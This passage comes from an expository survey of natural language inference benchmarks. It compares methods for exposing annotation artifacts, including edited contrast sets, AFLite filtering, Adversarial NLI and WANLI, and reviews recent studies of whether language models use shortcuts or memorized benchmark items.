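Rows irrelevant to the hypothesis raised the model's score on the original tables and lowered it on the altered ones. Jain and colleagues conclude that the model was probably using those rows as artifacts. The model may also have recognized the table's subject from them and answered from memory, which would help only when the table was accurate. Flipping the label by changing the table lowered accuracy more than flipping it by changing the hypothesis, as it did with the revised SNLI pairs.

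On Jain and colleagues' altered set, a hypothesis-only model scores 44.85%, which is 11 points above always guessing the most common label. They describe the two as close, but with 982 pairs the gap is far too large to be chance, so the hypotheses still contain cues to the label.

### Keeping only the items that a model gets wrong

Selecting items takes much less work than writing them. Gururangan and colleagues made their "hard" subsets from the test items that their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, which required training only one small classifier. On MultiNLI, the best of their three full models scored 77.0% overall and 64.1% on the hard items. On SNLI, the gap between the overall and hard scores was 13.8 points for the best of the 2018 models. When Nie and colleagues tested RoBERTa on SNLI a year later, it scored 92.7% overall and 84.5% on the hard subset, a gap of 8.2 points.

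A weak classifier that reads only hypotheses misses cues that involve both sentences. AFLite, a stronger filter that *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced for pronoun puzzles, looks for anything that makes an item predictable. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI in these steps:

1. Fine-tune a strong model, such as RoBERTa-Large, on a random tenth of the data, and don't use that tenth again.
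2. Use this model to turn each remaining example into a vector.
3. Train many simple linear classifiers on the vectors, each on a different random part of the data, and have each one label the examples it did not train on.
4. Score each example by how often those classifiers got it right.
5. Remove the most predictable examples and go back to step 3, stopping when few examples exceed a set threshold or the dataset reaches its minimum size.

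The predictability score of example *i* is

$$\tilde{p}(i) = \frac{|\{\hat{y} \in E(i) : \hat{y} = y_i\}|}{|E(i)|}$$

where *E(i)* is the collection of labels that the classifiers gave it and *y<sub>i</sub>* is its gold label. Repeating the steps matters. When Le Bras and colleagues removed the same number of examples in a single pass, RoBERTa-Large scored 72.1% on what remained, compared with 62.6% after the full procedure.

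| | SNLI (%) | SNLI filtered with RoBERTa (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 92.6 | 62.6 |
| BERT-Large | 91.3 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa-Large, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 77.8 |

The models in the last column also trained on filtered data, which has only 92,000 examples instead of 550,000. The smaller training set explains little of the fall in scores, because RoBERTa-Large scored 88.3% after training on 92,000 randomly chosen examples. Some of the fall is due to difficulty. People's scores also dropped by 10.3 points, so the filter kept a larger share of items that are hard, ambiguous or wrongly labeled. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that it may also discard items that are easy for good reasons. A linear classifier working from RoBERTa's vectors will get an item right as readily when the inference is plain as when a phrase gives away the label. The hypothesis-only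 score is still 15 points above chance, so much of the original bias remains.

AFLite's main advantage is that nobody has to guess what the artifacts are. Training on data filtered with AFLite also improved results on other tests. On the HANS items whose hypothesis is a stretch of the premise but does not follow from it, RoBERTa-Large scored 28.2% after training on all of SNLI, 46.3% after training on a third of it selected by AFLite, and 19.6% after training on a random third.

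### Writing until a model fails

Nie and colleagues built Adversarial NLI by having crowd workers write hypotheses to fool a model. Each worker received a premise and a target label, wrote a hypothesis and immediately saw the probability that the model gave each label. If the model chose the target label, the worker tried again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 times in later ones. Two other workers checked each hypothesis that fooled the model, and a third broke ties. The development and test sets included only hypotheses that passed this check, while the training set also included those the model labelled correctly. Nie and colleagues then trained a stronger model on the new data and began the next round.

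| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | BERT-Large | several RoBERTa models | several RoBERTa models |
| Premises | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and others |
| Hypotheses that fooled the model and passed the check (%) | 18.3 | 8.1 | 8.6 |
| Average tries per success | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Average time per success (seconds) | 199 | 355 | 284 |
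| RoBERTa, later trained on all rounds (%) | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
| The same, hypothesis only (%) | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 |
| RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, hypothesis only (%) | 33.1 | 29.4 | 32.2 |

The last row shows that cues from SNLI and MultiNLI don't help on this test. The row above it shows that the workers left new cues, since a model trained on the Adversarial NLI data can score 43–50% without seeing the premise. In rounds 2 and 3, reading the premise added only two or three points. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign of how hard the test is. It also means that a score in the high forties on those rounds is not evidence that a model is doing inference.

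Failure on Adversarial NLI has many possible causes. Its premises are several sentences long, whereas SNLI's are short photo captions. When an expert sorted 500 development items from each round, between 53% and 63% needed outside knowledge or reasoning from additional facts. The mix also shifted as the model changed, and numbers and quantities mattered in 38% of the round 1 items and 10% of the round 3 items. α2 was meant to hold all of this constant. Writing the α2 flips also took less time, an estimated 20 to 60 hours, whereas 1,200 items like those in Adversarial NLI would take about 94 hours at the average of 283 seconds per success.

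The 2022 dataset WANLI started from groups of MultiNLI examples with challenging reasoning patterns, identified from a trained model's behavior. GPT-3 wrote new examples with similar patterns, an automatic filter removed some, and crowd workers revised and labeled the rest, which left about 108,000 examples. A model still influences which examples are included, but no example has to fool it. The workers' labels also avoid the main weakness of purely automatic editing, although GPT-3's writing habits may remain after light revision.

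### Does a model in the loop make the test unfair?

A test set made only of one model's errors can rank models misleadingly. Suppose that models A and B each get 100 of 1,000 items wrong, and that 40 of those errors are the same. On a test made only of A's errors, A scores 0% and B scores 60%. A test made only of B's errors reverses the result, although the models are equally accurate. Suppose also that model C gets 200 items wrong but shares only 30 errors with A. C then scores 70% on A's errors, higher than B, even though it makes twice as many errors overall.

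Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to selecting test items that a particular model, the adversary, gets wrong. They argue that this gives developers the wrong incentive, because a new model can top the leaderboard by making different errors from the adversary. A developer could encourage this by avoiding the text on which the adversary trained. Bowman and Dahl also object that the method drops whatever the adversary already does well. If the adversary handles negation reliably, the test will contain few negations, and developers may not notice if a later model handles them badly.

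In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues used AFLite to filter the evaluation items of SNLI, MultiNLI and two question-answering datasets. They used 18 different models in turn as the adversary and scored all 18 on every filtered set. A stronger adversary generally made the set harder for all the models. When the adversary was the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa, no model scored above 45% on MultiNLI, though most had scored 80–90% before filtering.

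The models' ranking depended on which model was the adversary. Almost every model ranked several places lower on the set it had helped to filter, and none ranked higher. The tested model and the adversary had been fine-tuned separately, so sharing a pretrained base was enough to cause the drop.

Some of the reshuffling of the models is noise, as Phang and colleagues note. On the hardest filtered sets, scores on SNLI and MultiNLI were between about 35% and 45%, with neighboring models an average of 0.6 points apart. If 1,000 items remained after filtering, the standard error of the difference between two models would be about 2.2 points, so their order would be mostly chance. The adversary's fall is harder to attribute to noise because it happens nearly every time.

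Stronger adversaries also left more items on which SNLI's and MultiNLI's five annotators had disagreed. Some of those items are ambiguous and others are probably mislabeled, so a comparison of models depends on the least trustworthy labels. The same effect raises the share of wrong labels when a system like VAULT keeps only the items a classifier gets wrong.

Adversarial NLI shows signs of the same bias. After training on all the data, RoBERTa beat BERT by 5 points on MultiNLI. On round 1, which workers wrote to fool BERT, its lead was 16.4 points. On rounds 2 and 3, which they wrote to fool RoBERTa, the lead was less than one point. A penalty on the model that workers tried to fool would shift the lead in this direction, though differences in premises and training data could explain part of the shift. Phang and colleagues found that RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on rounds 2 and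 3, while most other models scored near chance. They are cautious about this result because only two of their models had served as adversaries.

Nie and colleagues partly address the worry about using a single model. From round 2 on, their system picked a model at random from several RoBERTa models at each turn, so workers couldn't exploit the quirks of one training run. These models still scored below chance as a group, which suggests that the workers had found weaknesses common to RoBERTa models. However, all the models had the same pretrained base. Nie and colleagues suggest putting more varied models in the loop, and if a test becomes too easy, workers can write another round.

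Phang and colleagues do not reject these tests either. Adversarial NLI was harder for every model they tried, and the strongest models still did relatively better on it. They advise researchers to score many models and never to judge a test's difficulty by the model that helped build it. Using several adversaries might spread the penalty among them, but it would not remove the bias toward items on which annotators disagree. The penalty on the original adversary probably matters less when the test is used on models from other families released years later, but the test still contains the doubtful labels.

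Bowman and Dahl also criticize tests that experts write. Researchers who write a test control the data they will use to judge their own systems, and they tend to choose phenomena that the field already studies. Such tests are fine for diagnosing a known weakness but are a poor guide to a model's weaknesses in general. HANS is open to this objection, since it covers three shortcuts chosen in advance.

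The objection has less force against edited test sets, because crowd workers supplied the topics and most of the wording, although experts do limit the range of changes. Bowman and Dahl themselves call contrast sets a promising compromise. Unlike templates, label-flipping edits can also reverse cues that the editor never suspected.

A test can also favor some models over others even if no model was used to choose its items. The stress tests apply the same rules to every example, but Naik and colleagues chose the rules after studying one model's errors. That model had the best MultiNLI score of the six they tested, but it came last on the word-overlap, negation, number and spelling tests. It may have been less robust than the others, but rules tailored to its weaknesses would also produce this result. Gardner and colleagues advise looking at a model's answers only for a few trial edits, which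 reduces this risk but does not remove it.

Keeping models out of the selection seems better for ranking them, since an expert's blind spots are less likely to favor one model over another. Writers who can see a model's answers are clearly better placed to find failures that nobody has imagined. Bowman and Dahl suggest a way to use both approaches, with an ordinary benchmark for regular comparisons and occasional competitions in which each system is attacked separately to measure how hard it is to find valid examples that fool it.

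### The methods side by side

The table places α2 among the alternatives. Costs refer to building the test, without the original dataset.

| Method | What changes | Does the label change? | Does a model influence the items? | Closeness to training data | Artifacts that remain | Cost | Likely reasons for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α2 | a few words of the hypothesis | yes, except for neutrals | no | very close, with some difference in topics | old cues, mostly pointing to the wrong label; neutral cues intact | roughly 20–60 hours for 1,200 flips | reliance on the wording of the hypothesis |
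| One-word swaps | one word in a copy of the premise | new pairs, mostly contradictions | no | known words and premises | 87% of labels are contradiction | word lists and three checks per pair | missing word knowledge, or the shared-words shortcut |
| HANS | whole sentences, from templates | new pairs, half of them entailments | no | distant; unusual grammar | patterns of the templates, which a model can learn by training on them | writing 30 templates | the shared-words shortcut, or unfamiliar grammar |
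| Stress tests | an added clause, a misspelling, an antonym or a number | no in four tests of six | one model's errors suggested the rules | ordinary pairs with odd additions, except for the number test | original cues in the four tests that keep the label | rules and small human checks | distraction, or a missing skill |
| Contrast sets | a small part of any input | usually | no, apart from a few trial edits | close | old cues, often pointing to the wrong label | about a person-week for 1,000 items | reliance on what the edit left in place |
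| TabPert | the table, the hypothesis or both | often | no | same topics, but partly false tables | enough for 45% without the table | hand edits to tables and sentences | hypothesis cues, or memorized facts |
| Hard subsets | nothing; selection only | no | yes, a weak classifier | same source, different mix | cues that the classifier missed, and reversed ones | training one small classifier | artifacts, or harder inferences |
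| AFLite | nothing; selection only | no | yes, a strong model | same source, more disputed labels | enough for 48.5% on SNLI without the premise | many small classifiers and a tenth of the data | weaknesses shared with the adversary, or doubtful labels |
| Adversarial NLI | new hypotheses | new pairs | yes, at every attempt | distant; longer premises and harder reasoning | new cues, enough for 43–50% without the premise | nearly five minutes per item, plus checking | shortcuts, hard reasoning or missing knowledge |
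| WANLI | new pairs by GPT-3 | new pairs | yes, in finding the patterns to imitate | patterns taken from MultiNLI | GPT-3's writing habits, where revision leaves them | generation, then human revision and labeling | difficulty with the chosen patterns |

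## Whether current language models still rely on the shortcuts

Most of the models tested above learned the task from a benchmark's own training data and picked up its artifacts there. With large language models, people instead write a prompt that explains the three labels and gives a premise and a hypothesis, and the model answers without any training on the benchmark. It never has to learn from SNLI's 550,000 training pairs that "sleeping" goes with contradiction.

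A current language model may have learned the shortcuts anyway. Language models train on huge collections of web text, which can include public benchmarks along with their labels. Developers also train some models on the task directly. Gupta and colleagues (2023) attribute the relatively good InfoTabS scores of Flan-T5, a family of models from Google, to earlier fine-tuning on natural language inference. Even a model that was not trained on any benchmark may associate a word like "nobody" with contradiction, since people mostly use it to deny something.

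### Scores on edited and harder tests

Nobody seems to have published an α2 score for a recent large language model. Evaluations still use InfoTabS, but as a single benchmark. *Table-R1* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 90.5% for GPT-4.1 and 91.9% for DeepSeek-V3, without separate scores for each test set. Both scores are above the 84% that a majority of five people reached on α1, but they probably come from an easier task. The paper classes InfoTabS as fact verification, for which it describes the correct answer as either "entailed" or "refuted", so it may have left out the neutral hypotheses. *Rethinking with Retrieval* (2023), an early test of prompting on InfoTabS, did leave them out because it is tricky to write worked reasoning for a neutral hypothesis. It also used only the development set. Testing a model on α2 would take only 1,800 prompts.

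The closest results on tables are from the GPT-3.5 era. GPT-3.5 scored 57.6% on Gupta and colleagues' edited hypotheses, 12 points below its 69.5% on the originals. But it lost 17 points on misspelled hypotheses, whose labels had not changed, and 16 on negated ones. Much of the loss therefore came from trouble with unusual text, and the result is weak evidence about newer models.

Better evidence comes from SNLI. In *Don't Learn, Ground*, Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) sampled hypotheses from the "easy" and "hard" subsets of Gururangan and colleagues. GPT-4o scored 96.3% on 276 easy items and 85.6% on 285 hard ones, a gap of 10.7 points with a margin of error of about 4.6. Its largest drop was on neutral hypotheses, from 94.3% to 74.3%. RoBERTa fine-tuned for the task had a gap of 15.8 points, but the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance. A prompted model also does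 worse when the usual cues point to the wrong label, though hard items may be harder for other reasons too.

They also ran a test that needs no training data, replacing every premise with "Something is happening", which makes nearly every hypothesis neutral, and checking how often a model still gave the original label. RoBERTa did so for 51.4% of the easy items and 28.1% of the hard ones, so it was often answering from the hypothesis alone. They did not report this test for GPT-4o reading text, but it would work on any model that accepts a prompt.

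Other researchers have altered facts in the tables. In *LLM-Symbolic Integration for Robust Temporal Tabular Reasoning* (2025), GPT-4o correctly answered 58.1% of questions about dates and durations from the original tables, but only 40.9% from the altered ones. When it used SQL, a database query language, the gap shrank from 17 points to 3. Questions about the altered tables were therefore not much harder in themselves. GPT-4o may have been answering partly from memory, which a database query bypasses.

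Memorized facts matter for α2 even though its tables are unaltered. A model that has learned that *In Rainbows* lasts 42 minutes can correctly judge both "less than 40 minutes long" and "more than 40 minutes long" without using the table. RoBERTa may have learned some such facts, and a large language model has learned many more. A good α2 score would show that the model wasn't relying on the wording of the hypothesis, but not that it had used the premise.

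*CRAFT* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses flipped statements to improve a model's answers rather than to test them. The system writes a counterfactual version of a statement, has the model reason through both versions, and weighs the evidence from each before answering. On TabFact, a set of true and false statements about Wikipedia tables, this raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 94.7% to 96.2% and the average across four models from 88.9% to 94.6%. The scores cover only the original statements, so they don't measure whether a model changes its answer when the label flips. Giving the counterfactual statements gold labels and scoring them too would turn the method into a contrast-set test.

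Training for table reasoning can also bring shortcuts back. Jiang, An and colleagues (2026), in *V-tableR1*, point out that a model rewarded only for its final answer gets as much reward for a lucky guess as for a correct derivation. They train a second model to score the reasoning steps and reduce the reward when a right answer follows from poor steps. An edited test set would be a natural way to check whether this works, since lucky guesses also count as correct on an ordinary one.

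### Removing the words a reader needs

In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed information that a person would need to find the correct label, rather than changing the label itself, and measured how much of the model's performance remained. In one of their main tests, they deleted every noun from both sentences. The made-up premise "The museum opened its new wing in October" would become "The opened its new in", and the hypothesis "The museum never opened a new wing" would become "The never opened a new".

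They tested four models with public weights (Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B and two sizes of OLMo 3) and four that companies host (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7). All but Grok 4.7 had to answer with one word, without reasoning first. For comparison, they also tested RoBERTa fine-tuned on the benchmarks.

Accuracy alone is a poor measure here because damaged input pushes language models toward one answer. Muse Glimmer gave a single label to 63% of MultiNLI items when the text was intact and to 96% when the nouns were removed. Where a model's scores for the three answer words were available, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore subtracted each word's average score over all items before choosing the highest. This removes a constant bias toward one answer without using the gold labels. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the correction raised the share of above-chance performance that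 remained on damaged input from 22% to 49%.

That share is their retention measure:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

Here *s*<sub>clean</sub> is the score on intact input, *s*<sub>pert</sub> is the score on damaged input, and *c* is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 33.3% for three labels. A model that loses nothing has an *R* of 100, and a model that falls to chance has an *R* of 0. On MultiNLI, the larger OLMo 3 scored 90.8% with intact input and 73.3% without nouns, so

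$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{73.3 - 33.3}{90.8 - 33.3} \approx 70$$

The model's score fell from 74.0% to 42.5% (*R* = 23) on the first round of Adversarial NLI, whose hypotheses people wrote to fool a model.

The table gives *R* without nouns, with Adversarial NLI averaged over its three rounds.

| System | MultiNLI, intact (%) | *R*, MultiNLI | Adversarial NLI, intact (%) | *R*, Adversarial NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
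| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

The systems that answer directly kept 36–72% of their above-chance performance on MultiNLI and 14–29% on Adversarial NLI. Size made little difference, since the two OLMo models kept 68% and 70% on MultiNLI. Scores on the intact examples suggest that Adversarial NLI is still difficult for models like these. Most of them beat the RoBERTa model trained on its data, but none reached 80%. The study leaves out the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better.

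Shortcuts in MultiNLI would explain the difference in retention, but so would the content of Adversarial NLI, whose items often depend on specific details. For example, when numbers were deleted, the four open-weight models' retention was 96–98% on MultiNLI but only 65–71% on Adversarial NLI. If an item is about which of two people won a prize, removing the names makes it impossible to answer, whether or not other items contain cues.

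The measure is also noisy when accuracy on intact input is low. OLMo 3 7B scored 50.1% on the second round of Adversarial NLI, so a one-point change in its accuracy on damaged input moves *R* by six points, compared with less than two on MultiNLI.

Grok 4.7 is the exception, with an *R* of 43 on MultiNLI and 38 on Adversarial NLI. Reasoning before answering may make a model rely less on surface cues. But Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran Grok 4.7 on only the first 400 items of each task and had to use its raw answers, and they urge caution. With so few items, the difference between its two values has a margin of error of roughly 15 points. Mistral Large 3, also scored on raw answers, had a difference of 13 points, so the two models may not differ in this respect.

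### Had the models read the benchmarks?

A model might also still answer correctly when words are missing because it has memorized the item. This is a serious possibility because MultiNLI is old and widely copied. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of memorization in three ways.

1. They hid one content word in each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to guess it. It was right on 43–70% of sentence-pair items when the word could also appear in the other sentence, but most of that was copying. When the hidden word appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to 23–35%, and it was about the same for MultiNLI as for Adversarial NLI.
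2. They measured how likely a model found the rarest words in each item, since text that a model has trained on tends to surprise it less. For OLMo 3 32B, the first two rounds of Adversarial NLI looked the most familiar. Qwen3.8-27B did not have this pattern.
3. They searched the public training text of OLMo 2, the previous version, for exact runs of 13 words from the benchmarks. They found 72% and 71% of the premises from the first two rounds of Adversarial NLI, but only 21% of MultiNLI's. Long hypotheses rarely turned up in either.

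The second and third results probably both occurred because the Adversarial NLI premises come from Wikipedia, which the models were trained on. The results don't suggest that the models were also trained on the benchmark's questions and labels. The models did worst on Adversarial NLI without nouns, where they should have done best if familiar text made them robust.

A comparison of individual items supports the same conclusion. For each of the four open-weight models, the study compared items whose premises were in the training text with items whose premises were not, on four test sets and under five kinds of damage. The 80 differences averaged −0.8 points. Seven had a 95% interval that excluded zero, some in each direction, compared with about four expected by chance.

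Cues in the hypothesis predicted robustness for at least some models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis divided the MultiNLI items by whether a simple hypothesis-only classifier got them right. With nouns removed, the larger OLMo 3 lost 7.5 points less on the items the classifier got right than on the others. With only nouns and verbs left, it lost more on those items. This edit removes "not", "no" and "never", the strongest cues in MultiNLI. The smaller OLMo 3 and Qwen3.8-27B showed the same pattern. The hosted models did not, and GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the items the classifier got right when nouns were removed.

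These checks can't rule out memorization. They cover OLMo 2's training text rather than OLMo 3's, sample only two runs of words per sentence, and miss paraphrased or reformatted copies. The companies behind the hosted models have not released the models' training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis acknowledge that they can't rule out memorization, so they also wrote new items.

### New items that no model had read

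They took sentences from Wikipedia articles created after 1 September 2026 and from Wikipedia's current-events pages after that date. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, which were not among the eight language models under test, wrote a hypothesis for each label in two styles. For one style, the models followed MultiNLI's instructions to its annotators and imitated examples from its training data. For the other, the models were told to avoid well-known cues, such as negation in contradictions.

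Fourteen volunteers labeled the items without seeing the intended labels. The study kept an item only if every label it received matched the intended one and nobody flagged a problem. This left 168 items in the MultiNLI style and 148 without cues. Another 52 items paired sentences from the first and current versions of new articles, bringing the total to 368.

The two styles differed as intended. The hypothesis-only classifier, trained on MultiNLI, correctly labeled 65.5% of the MultiNLI-style items and 41.9% of the cue-free ones. Negation words appeared in 39% of the MultiNLI-style contradictions and in none of the cue-free ones.

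| Model | Cue-free items, intact (%) | *R* without nouns, MultiNLI style | *R* without nouns, cue-free | *R* with only nouns and verbs, MultiNLI style | *R* with only nouns and verbs, cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97.3 | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 98.0 | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 94.6 | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98.0 | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 94.6 | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
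| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.6 | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 93.2 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 93.9 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

With the nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style items than on the cue-free items. When only nouns and verbs remained, all seven models tested kept more on the cue-free items. Memorization can't explain this, because the items were new. With about 150 items in each style, the margin of error on one model's difference is roughly 15 points, so the 4-point difference for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is weak evidence by itself. The agreement among the models is better evidence, though their results are not independent because they all saw the same items.

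With intact text, the models score 93–98% on the cue-free items, so they can draw these inferences without the usual cues. Their scores on text without nouns suggest that they can also use cues. On intact MultiNLI-style items, the inference and the cue nearly always lead to the same answer, so a model's score doesn't show whether it used the inference, the cue, or both.

How much of this counts as a shortcut is less clear. In the museum example, the premise without nouns still says that something opened, and the hypothesis still says that something never did. A person could reasonably guess contradiction from the two sentences together, because "never" is real evidence about the label and removing nouns leaves it in place. Removing the whole premise avoids this problem. Six of the models then kept 17–39% of their above-chance performance on MultiNLI, and OLMo 3 32B still got about 56% of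 the items right, about as many as a classifier trained on MultiNLI's hypotheses. But the six models also kept 15–37% on Adversarial NLI, which has fewer cues, so some of those answers may come from general knowledge.

In a second experiment, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, and removed the passages that contain the answers. Five models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance, measured by how well their scores separated "yes" from "no". A classifier that saw only the questions did no better than always guessing the more common answer, so the models probably answered from their knowledge of biology. Models could also be relying on knowledge in InfoTabS, which has tables about films and albums.

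The new set has other weaknesses, most of them noted in the paper. Most items have a label from only one volunteer, and none of the volunteers is a native English speaker. The cue-free hypotheses are longer, so the two styles differ in more than their cues. All the results come from one prompt per task and from English text. Keeping only the items on which the volunteers agreed with the intended label also made the set easy. Intact scores are 93–100%, so the set can't separate strong models.

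The new items lack the conflict between cue and inference that label-flipping edits create. Results on the cue-free items show that models can do the task without cues, but not whether they follow the cue or the inference when the two conflict. The hard SNLI items come closer to testing this, and GPT-4o did worse on them.

### What a public edited test set is worth

The α2 hypotheses and labels have been public since 2020, so models may have trained on them. Suppose that a model remembers the labels of a share *m* of the items and has accuracy *a* on the rest. Its score is then

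$$m + (1 - m)a$$

With *a* = 65% and *m* = 30%, this comes to 75.5%, about what the 2020 RoBERTa-Large model scored on α1. If the model has memorized the same share of α1, the gap between the two sets is multiplied by 1 − *m*, so a true gap of 9.3 points would look like 6.5. Contamination can therefore make a model look less reliant on a shortcut than it is.

A low score on α2 is still evidence of failure, since remembering the right labels could only have raised the score. A high score is much weaker evidence of success when the model's training data is unknown.

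Related fields have the same problem. *The Illusion of Generalization* (2026) examined benchmarks for language models that make predictions from tables, and found that the datasets on which these models did best were often contaminated. In some cases the training and test data overlapped completely. The standard check for duplicates missed some of the leaks.

One response is to rebuild old benchmarks automatically around recent real-world knowledge, as *CoreEval* (2025) does. Rebuilding RTE, an older entailment benchmark, raised Llama3-8B's F1 score from 76.0 to 82.2, although the model's average over five datasets fell from 69.7 to 67.1. If memorization had inflated the old RTE score, a fall would have been more likely. But the rebuild may also have made the items easier, so the change in score can't isolate the effect of contamination. People would have to answer both versions to settle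 whether the items became easier.

Making new edits to the hypotheses in a public benchmark is a quick alternative. A model that has memorized an item will tend to repeat the old label after an edit changes the correct one, so the edits detect memorization as well as shortcuts. At Gardner and colleagues' editing speed, 300 new label-changing edits would take 5 to 15 hours. But the premises stay the same, so a model can still use what it has learned about them.

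New premises remove that advantage too. For a set like α2, a builder could collect info-boxes about albums, films and people that entered Wikipedia after the models' training data ended. Annotators would write hypotheses, editors would change them to flip the labels, and the test would include both versions. Human-written hypotheses would avoid the strong patterns in model-written ones, but the builder would still need to check how well a model does when it sees only the hypotheses.

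An adversarial test set doesn't stay useful for long once it is public, because later models can train on it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept their items private until publication and told their volunteers not to paste them anywhere online. Sending items to a hosted model also discloses them to the company that runs it. A builder could release part of the set for others to inspect and keep the rest private for testing later models. A much better score on the public part than on the private part would suggest contamination.
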